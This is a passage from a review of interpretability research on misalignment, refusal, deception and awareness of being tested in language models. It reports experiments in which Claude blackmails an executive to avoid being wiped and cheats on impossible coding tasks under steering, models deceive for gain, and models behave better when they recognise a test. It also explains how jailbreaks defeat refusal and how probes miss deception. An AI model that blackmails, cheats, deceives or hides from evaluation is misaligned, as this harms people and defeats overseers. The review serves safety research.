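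The method may have produced some of this agreement, because the medical model wrote all the answers and all three searches worked back from the same layer. The same heads might also respond strongly to any fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir could have tested this by running the same search on a fourth copy, trained on good medical advice, but they used it only to check that replacing the medical model's five heads had little effect on a harmless model.

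To test whether the heads matter, researchers replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those the original model produces on the same text. Unlike zeros, these values suit the prompt. Each model answered nine prompts 16 times.

| Misaligned answers (%) | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
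| Five random heads replaced | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

For each model, ablating the top five heads reduced misalignment more than ablating any of ten random sets of heads from the same layers, and the answers remained coherent. So five of the 576 heads can control most of the misalignment in two of the models, at least on nine prompts.

The five heads account for only part of the shift. On ten other prompts, copying them into the original model closed about 22 percent of the gap at layer 23 for the medical model, 48 percent for the financial model and 52 percent for the sports model. The rest of the shift must come from other heads or from MLP blocks.

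Haseeb and Tahir also tested whether the three shared heads have the same effect in different models, by transplanting their outputs from one model (the donor) to another (the target). They measured S, the target's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one, and calculated

recovery = (S with donor's heads − S with original heads) / (S with own heads − S with original heads)

In the financial model, S averaged 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's heads and −0.037 with the medical model's heads. The medical heads therefore recovered 0.070 of the 0.120 difference between the first two, or 58 percent. Averaging the ratio over prompts instead gives 0.59, as in the table.

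| Donor | Medical target | Financial target | Sports target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Financial | 1.10 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1 |

On average, the financial and sports heads are almost interchangeable, while the medical heads have a weaker effect in the other models. Results for single prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73, so the heads may not perform the same computation even where their averages are similar.

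The evidence for a shared circuit is also incomplete, because nobody has yet replaced only the shared heads and counted the misaligned answers the models write. The transplants involved only the shared heads, but they measured preferences between fixed answers. The test of the models' own written answers replaced five heads in each model, including two that were not common to all three. The three models were also trained from the same starting model, which makes it more likely that training would use the same heads in each. Haseeb and Tahir do not claim to have found a complete circuit.

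### Emotion concepts in Claude

Directions can also control misbehaviour in a model that nobody has deliberately misaligned. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, and the researchers averaged its activations over those stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated differences.

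The directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. The "terrified" direction was more active when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000 mg, although the rest of the message was identical and cheerful.

In one test, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who plans to wipe Claude is having an affair. When the researchers added the "desperate" direction, at 5 percent of the typical size of the residual stream, Claude blackmailed the executive in 72 percent of trials. When they subtracted it, Claude never did. In a set of impossible programming tasks, Claude cheated about 5 percent of the time with the direction subtracted and about 70 percent of the time with it added, at twice the strength used in the blackmail test. The text often showed no sign of desperation, so someone reading only Claude's reasoning could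 have missed the direction's influence.

Strengthening an emotion can increase a behaviour up to a point and then reduce it. Adding a little anger made Claude more likely to blackmail, but adding a lot made it less likely, because Claude exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

These directions mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase, not a lasting mood. That emotion can belong to Claude, the user or a character. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect a speaker's persistent emotional state, even when the speaker was hiding it or discussing something else. The probe did much better than chance on dialogues like its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. If Claude keeps track of a character's mood, it may do so by looking back at earlier text when needed, without keeping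 any one direction active.

### What a trait direction locates

A researcher can intervene on a direction that controls a trait, but the mechanism also includes whatever activates the direction and whatever turns it into words. Two models could share a toxic persona feature but activate it in different situations, one mainly when a question resembles code and the other mainly when someone asks for advice. Steering would work in both because it adds the feature whatever the prompt, so it would not reveal which prompts activate the feature naturally. Developers most need that information when a failure is rare.

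The same distinction may help explain why deliberate attempts to improve a model's character can have limited effects. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, adding a direction for honesty might make a model more honest in every context, while training might strengthen that direction only in conversations like the training examples.

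Trait directions therefore seem to be points that much of a behaviour passes through, not the whole mechanism, and some of the behaviour may bypass them. Ablating Olmo's own direction at one layer removed about 70 percent of its misaligned answers, and the rest may have depended on other directions or layers.

Haseeb and Tahir traced the behaviour one step further back, to attention heads. But those heads may only be passing on changes from earlier layers, because copying a head's output also copies the effects of everything that fed into it. A researcher could test this by giving the original model only the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights of the three shared heads. If the model became misaligned, those heads would be a source of the behaviour rather than only passing on earlier changes.

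## Refusal, deception and awareness of being tested

Researchers know what causes emergent misalignment, but they usually don't know what causes refusal, deception or awareness of being tested. For each of these three behaviours, one can ask how well defined it is, what researchers have found inside models that correlates with it, whether changing that part changes the behaviour, and whether the result holds in new settings. Refusal has the clearest definition and the most compact mechanism, while deception, at least when treated as a single behaviour, has neither a clear definition nor a compact mechanism.

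### Refusal and its wording

Refusal is easy to recognise because a model that declines a request usually does so in its first few words. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared a model's scores for openings such as "Sorry" with its scores for openings such as "Sure". The higher-scoring type of opening matched whether the model then refused or complied on 94 to 100 percent of harmful prompts in three model families.

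In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in many chat models depends on roughly one direction. Later researchers found that several directions contribute. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested four models and found that refusal still had a single point of failure, so the additional directions evidently could not sustain refusal on their own.

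Liu and his colleagues identified 50 "safety neurons" among the 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, all in the last fifth of the layers. Removing them changed the form of the reply to 80 percent of 520 harmful requests, but the model complied with only three requests, adding disclaimers each time. Most often, it replaced a stock phrase about being unable to help with a warning that the request was illegal and unethical. Liu and his colleagues conclude that these neurons control a template for refusing, and that more robust knowledge of harm lies elsewhere in the model.

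A smaller test in the same paper is less reassuring, with 12 of 14 refusals counted as having turned into compliance. The test examined only the first 60 tokens of each reply, so some of the replies counted as compliance may have been leading up to a warning. The evidence that these neurons affect wording is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model is equally safe without them.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that refusal might be compact because control becomes concentrated when later training opposes a habit from pretraining, such as complying with every request. Of the eight behaviours they tested in Qwen3-4B, only refusal and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken claims) depended on the neurons their method found. Removing the neurons it found for arithmetic, factual recall or choice of language had no effect. If this explanation is right, other behaviours that come from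 safety training might be compact too. But the method ranks neurons by their direct effect on the model's opening words, so it would miss neurons that act through later layers. Arora and colleagues found neurons that change factual answers in another model, so factual recall may be less distributed than this comparison suggests.

The 50 neurons had a similar effect on 200 new harmful prompts, but corresponding neurons mattered less in Llama-3.2-3B and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. When the researchers repeated the search in Qwen3-4B with prompts about suicide, about a third of the neurons were different, and the most important neuron from the general search did not rank in the top 500. Removing the group from the general search made the model's replies to 7 of 17 suicide prompts firmer.

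### Refusal on several pathways

Coalson and Hong examined six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The prompts looked very different, but all six kinds weakened the model's activity along the same direction. This single point of failure is convenient for researchers but dangerous for developers. Blocking each kind of attack separately would leave it in place.

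Coalson and Hong want refusal to be "fail-closed", so that a model still refuses when part of the mechanism fails. They train the model in rounds. Each round identifies a direction on which refusal currently depends, then teaches the model to refuse without that direction or any found earlier. Across five models, this cut the success rate of attacks by 90 to 97 percent, to an average of 1.6 percent. The models still complied with 88.5 percent of harmless requests in tests of excessive refusal. Further analysis indicated that the models had learned several directions that could each sustain refusal.

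If developers deliberately built refusal on several redundant pathways, ablating one would change little, and a later researcher might wrongly conclude that refusal was spread throughout the model. The developers would know this was wrong because they would have a list of the directions from training. No such list exists for behaviours that nobody deliberately built on several pathways.

### The moment of commitment to deceive

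Deception is harder to define. A false statement may be a mistake or part of a story, and a true one can mislead. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, avoided judging each case by building five environments in which software could compare a model's words or actions with the facts:

- A card player announces the rank of cards placed face down.
- A guide earns money for every instruction given to someone in a maze.
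- A financial adviser earns the highest commission on the worst product.
- A car seller knows about defects that the buyer asks about.
- A job candidate can invent a better offer from another employer.

Nobody told the models to deceive, but they could gain by doing so. Four models wrote out their reasoning before acting. To find where a model became committed to deception, the researchers kept its reasoning up to sentence k, had the model write 50 new continuations, and calculated

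p(k) = (number of deceptive continuations) / 50

If the estimated probability of deception is 0.2 after sentence 11 of a reasoning trace and 0.7 after sentence 12, then sentence 12 made deception much more likely. Merrill and Srivastava called any change larger than 0.3 a commitment juncture. They analysed 100,000 reasoning traces this way and estimated the probability for about 1.46 million sentences.

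Many deceptive traces had no such point. A sharp rise appeared in 58 percent of one model's deceptive traces, but in only 16 percent of those from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. When a sharp rise did appear, it came on average between 57 and 67 percent of the way through the reasoning. In the remaining traces, the model may have drifted towards deception gradually, or the situation may have made deception likely from the start.

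The researchers also looked for attention heads, to locate the deception in the network as well as in the text. At each commitment juncture, they took the deceptive sentence and an honest sentence the model could have written instead, and patched head outputs from the honest version into the deceptive one. They chose the heads using only the card game. The sets ranged from 8 heads (0.8 percent of the model's heads) to 128 (8.3 percent). Patching them made the deceptive sentence 46 to 75 percent less likely in the card game, and 31 to 77 percent less likely in the other four environments. Patching random heads usually had an effect below 15 percent.

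This is some of the best evidence that different kinds of deception share components. However, it concerns the probability of one particular sentence, and a model can deceive with a different one. When Merrill and Srivastava steered the selected heads in one model while it wrote freely, deception fell only from 63 to 52 percent. They steered for just 50 tokens, so a longer intervention might reduce it further.

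It is also unclear whether the heads are specific to deception or help the model choose any course of action. A researcher could check by patching between two honest sentences that lead to different moves. The labels are uncertain too, because the maze environment counts every instruction off the shortest route as deceptive. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that a model that is merely bad at mazes would therefore be labelled deceptive.

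### A truth direction that turns

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied a simpler case, a model that lies because it is told to. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether statements were true, and instructed it either to be honest or to lie. In each layer, they computed a truth direction for each instruction, the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. The two directions were nearly parallel once the model had separated true statements from false ones. They began to diverge at about layer 9 and were almost opposite by the late layers.

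This rotation could make a probe's results badly wrong. Suppose that in a late layer the truth direction is (1, 0) when the model is honest and (−1, 0) when it lies. A probe trained on honest answers uses the first coordinate, so it would label true statements false whenever the model lied. It would be detecting the answer the model was about to give rather than whether the statement was true. In a middle layer, where the two directions are at right angles, the same probe would detect nothing.

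The heads with the most influence on lying were concentrated in layers 13 to 15 of the model's 32. When Yang and colleagues copied the average outputs of a handful of heads from lying runs into honest ones, they reproduced most of the shift towards the false answer, and the truth direction also rotated. Random heads had almost no effect on the answer or the rotation. The researchers infer that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, but do not claim that the rotation causes the lie. Instructed lying thus seems to be triggered by a localized set of heads, which change a distributed representation.

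The rotation also occurs in a task that doesn't involve lying. The researchers told the model that Alice and Bob were facing each other and that a plant was on Alice's left, then asked which side it was on for Bob. The direction for left and right rotated about as far as the truth direction had. If the same heads also serve this task, they belong to a general mechanism for reversing an answer. Sycophancy might seem more similar to lying, but when the model agreed with a user's mistaken opinion, the measured rotation was no larger than shuffled labels would produce.

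### How well detectors of deception transfer

Yang and colleagues also gave models a reason to lie without instructing them to. In one case, the model played a Volkswagen salesman, and a customer asked about a rigged emissions test. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise honest and dishonest runs from the path that activations take through the layers. The classifiers had three categories to choose from, so guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

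| Training data | Accuracy on instructed lies (%) | Accuracy on lies with an incentive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 90 | 68 |
| Lies with an incentive | 76 | 82 |

The classifiers lose accuracy in a new setting but remain well above chance. Merrill and Srivastava found something similar when they trained detectors of commitment on four environments and tested them on the fifth. The best detector for each model scored between 0.705 and 0.755, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors that used only the words of the reasoning scored between 0.47 and 0.54, so the model's internal state contained information about commitment that was missing from those words.

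Some of what transfers may not be deception. When Yang and colleagues told the model to lie and it answered truthfully anyway, its activations along the direction that separated the two conditions still resembled those of successful lies. A probe for that direction would detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the model obeyed. One of Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) has a section on a related problem, "internal conflation of roleplay with deception".

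### Deceptive output without a deceptive mechanism

A search for a deception circuit also fails if the examples of deception have some other cause. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes four mistaken inferences and tests each on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

| Mistaken inference | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A later answer reveals an earlier secret choice | Tell the model to choose one of ten options secretly, then ask which it chose | Answers varied across the ten options, though every run had been identical until the question |
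| A false answer is the one the model preferred | Compare the model's scores before it picks an answer | Random sampling sometimes picked a false answer when the model scored the true one higher |
| A preference for a false answer serves to mislead | Vary whether the recipient already knows the truth | Concealment was 33 points (Gemma) and 13 points (Qwen) higher when she did not know |
| The model devised the deceptive strategy | Supply a goal alone, or a goal and a tactic | Supplying the tactic raised concealment by a further 48 and 24 points |

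The secret choice is the clearest example of behaviour that looks deceptive but lacks the proposed mechanism. A model may say "7" in one run and "3" in another, although the runs were identical until the question and neither contained a hidden number of its own. The model then seems to have hidden a number and perhaps lied about it. A researcher who collected such answers as lies would be searching for a circuit behind lies that never happened. When the prompt did specify a secret number, both models reported it almost every time.

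The experiment on the recipient's knowledge supports the opposite conclusion. The model played a trading system that had used inside information and had to report to a manager. The payoff was the same whether or not the manager already knew about the inside information, so her knowledge itself affected how much the model preferred to conceal it. The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the questions. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the questions were framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when they were framed negatively.

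This contrast would be a better starting point for a search than a set of false statements. A researcher could look for parts of the model whose removal eliminates the effect of the manager's knowledge but leaves the model able to say what she knows. Such parts would be involved in misleading someone, not just in saying something false.

### Suppressing awareness of being tested

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results don't show how it behaves otherwise. Researchers measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by reading what the model writes, applying probes to its activations, and checking whether its behaviour changes.

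Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. The researchers used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was in a test more than 80 percent of the time and never misbehaved. The researchers then steered against 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one saying that the assistant was being tested and one saying that it was talking to a user.

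Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Steering against some of them also raised misbehaviour, to 8 or 9 percent at most. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so general damage to the model does not easily explain the increase. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of these scenarios without steering, which suggests the newer model's improvement did not come only from recognising tests.

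Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but it stayed at zero on scenarios about financial crime. In an earlier version of the model, tested without steering, the activity of four of the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly. These directions therefore account for a small part of the model's behaviour in the tests. Anthropic does not know how they influence that behaviour, and notes that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

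Another explanation is that the directions mix awareness with good behaviour, so that suppressing one suppresses the other. Anthropic considered this unlikely but could not rule it out. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of mixture in another model, QwQ-32B.

Researchers identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity changed most when a model wrote that it was being tested. Holding these neurons at their usual values for other text nearly eliminated such remarks. Across several models and benchmarks, the rate fell from between 12.6 and 51.8 percent to at most 1.4 percent, and holding neurons found with one benchmark also worked on others. The intervention also reduced the activity that a separate probe associated with testing, even when the researchers kept the text the same. But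 it made QwQ-32B refuse harmful requests less often, including in responses that never mentioned a test. The remarks themselves explained only 4 to 10 percent of this change, while about half came from the neurons' own contribution to refusal.

Many of the "awareness neurons" help to produce refusal directly, so their label is too narrow, like that of the "Donkey Kong transistor". A researcher who saw only the behaviour might instead say that the model refuses because it knows it is being tested. The set of 5,000 neurons is also much larger than the set of 50 that affected the wording of refusals in Qwen3-4B.

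### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

The three measures of evaluation awareness often disagree. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from real conversations using directions in the activations of six open models. But the correlation between this internal signal and what each model wrote never exceeded 0.19, and it was mostly no better than for random directions. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because every prompt in the comparison came from a test and at least 93.9 percent of the responses showed no sign of awareness, which left little variation in either measure. Adding the direction to four of the models made them mention tests more often, so it can influence these remarks even if it does not normally predict them.

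*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared detection of tests, changes in behaviour and response to steering across as many as 37 open models. Only one of 15 correlations between these measures was statistically significant. Some apparent awareness was a reaction to the prompt's format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distinguished tests from real conversations better than chance, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the link between a prompt's purpose and its format.

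In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues told 35 models either that a harmful request was real or that a grader would assess the response. If the models were safer only because they recognised a test, these messages should have had opposite effects. Instead, both lowered the average compliance rate, from 18 percent to 12 and 13 percent. Perhaps both messages signalled that the answer mattered.

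The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also distinguishes between whether a model can recognise a test and whether it says so unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both in four models, and also tested whether the models would sabotage safety research. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research institute IAPS, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent.

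In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Tests and real use also seemed largely distinguishable in the model's internal representations, but the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Whether "deception" names one function

"Refusal", "deception" and "awareness of being tested" each cover several things, any of which can occur without the others. A model can stop using a stock refusal and still warn the user, or recognise a test without saying so. "Deception" covers bluffing about cards, hiding a car's defects and lying on instruction, which require different knowledge and may have different causes. The same difficulty arose with broad misalignment, which involved several persona features.

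If a label covers several functions, a failed search for one circuit is weak evidence about whether each function is localized. Suppose a model deceives in three equally common ways, each of which depends on its own 20 heads. Removing one head reduces its own kind of deception by 3 percentage points and leaves the others unchanged, so in a dataset that mixes all three kinds, the overall rate falls by only 1 point. A researcher who ignores effects smaller than 2 points will find no circuit, although every kind of deception depends on a small one. If she lowers her threshold, she may instead find all 60 heads and report a single large circuit. Rai and colleagues obtained a combined circuit like this when they mixed arithmetic with questions about boxes.

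The evidence so far suggests that different kinds of deception share some mechanisms but not all. The heads from the card game also reduced the probability of deceptive sentences in car sales and job negotiations, which would be surprising if each kind had an entirely separate mechanism. But the detectors lost accuracy when the setting changed. The shared part may also not be specific to deception, because reporting someone else's left and right involves a similar rotation. The word "deception" may therefore cover several mechanisms, some of which are also used in harmless tasks.

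Splitting a behaviour into kinds carries the same risk as choosing a basis freely, so a researcher should choose the kinds before searching, for example by separating false claims from omissions and instructed lies from unprompted ones. She could then find the heads for each kind, remove each set separately, and measure the effect on every kind of deception and on honest tasks of similar difficulty. If removing each set affected only its own kind, "deception" would be a name for several functions. It would be much closer to a name for one function if removing any of the sets affected every kind of deception but not the honest tasks. Merrill and Srivastava have made some of these measurements for one set, the heads chosen in the card game.

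## What each safety purpose needs from localization

Suppose that in a test like Anthropic's blackmail scenario, a model threatens to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. A researcher might want to detect other threats before the model makes them, explain why it made this one, remove the tendency, or show that the tendency is gone. Each purpose requires more from the search for circuits than the one before.

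### Noticing a threat

To notice threats early, the researcher can train a probe on activations from runs that ended in blackmail and runs that didn't. The plan to blackmail only has to leave a trace that a weighted sum of activations can detect, and the weights can cover every neuron in a layer. The researcher therefore doesn't need a unique or small circuit, or a compact description of how the model arrives at blackmail.

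Redundancy usually helps a probe, because adding up many noisy copies of a signal makes it easier to detect. Degeneracy is more dangerous, because a probe trained on one route to a behaviour could miss another. For example, a model might blackmail someone out of something like desperation in one run and after a calculation about its assigned goal in another. If the two leave different traces, a probe trained only on the desperate runs could miss the others.

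A probe can also fail in a new setting because it learned to detect something that accompanied the behaviour in its training examples. Suppose every blackmail run involved an affair and no harmless run did. Let p be 1 if the model is planning a threat, and let s be 1 if the emails reveal an affair; each is 0 otherwise. Either one separates the training examples perfectly, so training could well settle on the score ½p + ½s. A model that helps a lawyer with a divorce case involving an affair would then score ½, and so would a model that threatens an accountant over embezzlement, so no threshold could separate the two.

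Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark while catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and missing strategic deception. The team had also expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to work better in new settings than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not.

A probe can find only what it was trained to find. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering work better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

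### Explaining one incident

To explain the threat, the researcher needs to find a small set of parts or directions that produced it in this run. She doesn't need a circuit for blackmail in general, so it doesn't matter that other runs may use different ones. Nanda thinks this kind of problem is very tractable. His example is a model that puts a serious security flaw into monitoring code. The model might just be confused, and he thinks developers won't respond properly unless someone can show what happened and why.

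Redundancy can still hide the cause. If either the news of the shutdown or an instruction to pursue its goal at all costs would have been enough to make the model produce the threat, removing only one won't stop the threat, so neither will seem to matter. The researcher can remove two influences at a time, but 20 possible influences make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

She may be able to start with the prompt rather than the model's internals. DeepMind's researchers looked for the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from resisting shutdown. In the blackmail case, she could delete the instruction about the goal, or add that the company will keep the model running, and see whether the threat disappears. She would then know which parts of the situation mattered and where to look inside the model.

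### Removing the behaviour

Disabling one circuit removes a model's tendency to blackmail only if no other circuit can produce it. Anger as well as desperation made Claude more likely to blackmail, so subtracting the "desperate" direction might not prevent blackmail caused by anger.

Researchers also hoped that finding where a model stores something would tell them where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing. For example, they took a prompt that asks which city the Space Needle is in, added random noise to the words "Space Needle", and restored the original activations a few layers at a time. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, those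 layers would score

(0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.54

Then they edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, they worked slightly worse on facts with higher tracing scores (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8 percent.

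These figures are a slightly unfair test of tracing, because ROME's average score was above 96 percent in every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Researchers could overwrite a fact in nearly any layer, probably because an edit doesn't have to erase anything. It can add a stronger signal for the new answer at any point before the output. The old fact may survive underneath, so this kind of edit isn't enough for someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability.

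"The model stores the fact here" can mean that researchers can read the fact from a small part of the model, that changing the part's activations changes the answer, or that changing its weights changes the answer without damaging anything else. By August 2026, several studies had compared the effects of changing activations and changing weights, but nobody had rigorously measured all three for the same facts. Later results mostly support Hase and colleagues. Wang and Veitch found that intervening on randomly chosen attention heads worked about as well as intervening on heads chosen by localization. Lee and colleagues found that confining unlearning to the weights known to hold some knowledge did not always help. But location still matters somewhat, since Pan and colleagues made edits more specific by targeting individual neurons instead of whole layers.

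Finding a part of a model and then intervening on it is still a common approach. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, is organized around it.

### Similar features with different effects

Suppressing a feature that is active during a behaviour may not change the behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary results, describes two features that were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" Both seemed to represent green, and they responded to similar text and directly promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

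The two features had different effects because they connected to different later features. The effective one connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connected to features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours in code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature did change the answer.

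They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 which one in each group would change a given answer. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first, and guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activated each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw the later features each one influenced most. The gain is modest, and ten groups is a small sample.

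The same method worked on blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers strengthened several features related to desperation, one at a time, and only one made the model blackmail. That feature connected to features for acting on desperation, whereas the others connected to features for discussing it. A researcher therefore knows which feature to monitor, but can't conclude that suppressing it would prevent blackmail, because the behaviour may have other causes.

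### Showing that a behaviour is absent

Suppose the researcher finds a circuit for blackmail, disables it, and sees no threats in 10,000 further tests. A second circuit might still produce a threat once in every 100,000 conversations. The chance that 10,000 tests would all miss it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90 percent. If the model had a million conversations a day, it would make about ten threats a day.

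Looking inside the model does not necessarily solve this problem. Researchers have found alternative circuits even for choosing between two names, and an alternative may look nothing like the circuit she already knows. If her search finds no other circuit, she may only have searched the wrong parts or used the wrong prompts. Even if the circuit is unique, she has to know that it is, which would require accounting for everything else in the model that could lead to a threat, including whatever her sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

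In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said he did not see "a realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give such guarantees. Wiblin summarized a more modest hope of picking up 90 percent of the concepts a model is using 90 percent of the time, which would miss roughly a fifth of them. A monitor with such gaps could still be useful, but it could not establish that a concept is absent.

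### Deciding in advance where a model learns something

If developers can't find where a model has stored an ability, they can try to choose the place before training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing how a model learns from each example. Ordinary training computes a gradient, which shows how to change every weight to reduce the error on that example. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask, usually of zeros and ones, that depends on the example. Researchers can use this to direct what a model learns from text about viruses into a few chosen neurons, then delete those neurons after training.

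The researchers tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons initially raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and by 1.69 on virology text, so the neurons had evidently learned much more than virology. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on ordinary text and tried to reteach it virology with two documents. Afterwards, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on virology text, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. This comparison favours the method somewhat, because the model had more ordinary text than virology text to recover with.

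The virology loss stayed high even when the researchers left the 20 routed words out of the calculation. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once certain neurons handle a topic, the model also uses them on related unlabelled text, so the other neurons have less error to correct and learn less about the topic. In a smaller model, researchers labelled only some of the stories about forests and trees, and gradient routing removed the topic more thoroughly than training without the labelled stories did. However, gradient routing also made the model perform worse on other stories, and its results depended heavily on the choice of settings.

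At Anthropic, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues refined this approach into selective gradient masking (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025). They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Biology articles updated only the reserved parts. On a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles updated the whole model.

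After the researchers deleted the reserved parts, the model was worse at biology than models of equal general ability that had never seen the biology articles. Articles on other subjects also contain some biology, and the reserved parts had probably absorbed much of it. They then retrained each model on biology and counted the training steps each needed to match a model that had learned biology normally.

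| How they removed biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Retraining a finished model to forget | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

In another experiment, they removed Spanish from a model that had learned English and Spanish. When 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as a normal model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent as many. This leakage shrank as they enlarged the model from 8 to 64 million parameters.

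Masking made the Wikipedia model perform as if it had been trained with about 5 or 6 percent less compute. That is a small loss, but these models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text, not what they could do. The researchers also expect that a user could restore missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt.

The ability to blackmail would be harder to confine to one part of a model than knowledge of biology. A model could learn it from crime novels, news reports or advice on negotiation, and it must understand threats and secrets to help someone who is being blackmailed. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that overlap with it. They separated two behaviours in a toy experiment by training an agent on a five-by-five grid to reach a diamond with one module and a ghost with another. But these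 behaviours are easy to label, and the agent didn't need one to do the other.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gradient routing confines one chosen subject to part of a model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make all of a model's circuits smaller. They trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

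They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks.

One circuit determines whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another encodes which type it is. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the type from the second. The whole circuit has nine connections, and its main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. A person could reasonably hope to check them all, which is necessary to support a claim that something is absent. A circuit for counting brackets had about 1,500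 such connections, but it still helped researchers predict an error. Because the circuit averages over the preceding text, they expected the model to lose track of brackets in a very long list, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

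Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect them ever to match the best ordinary models.

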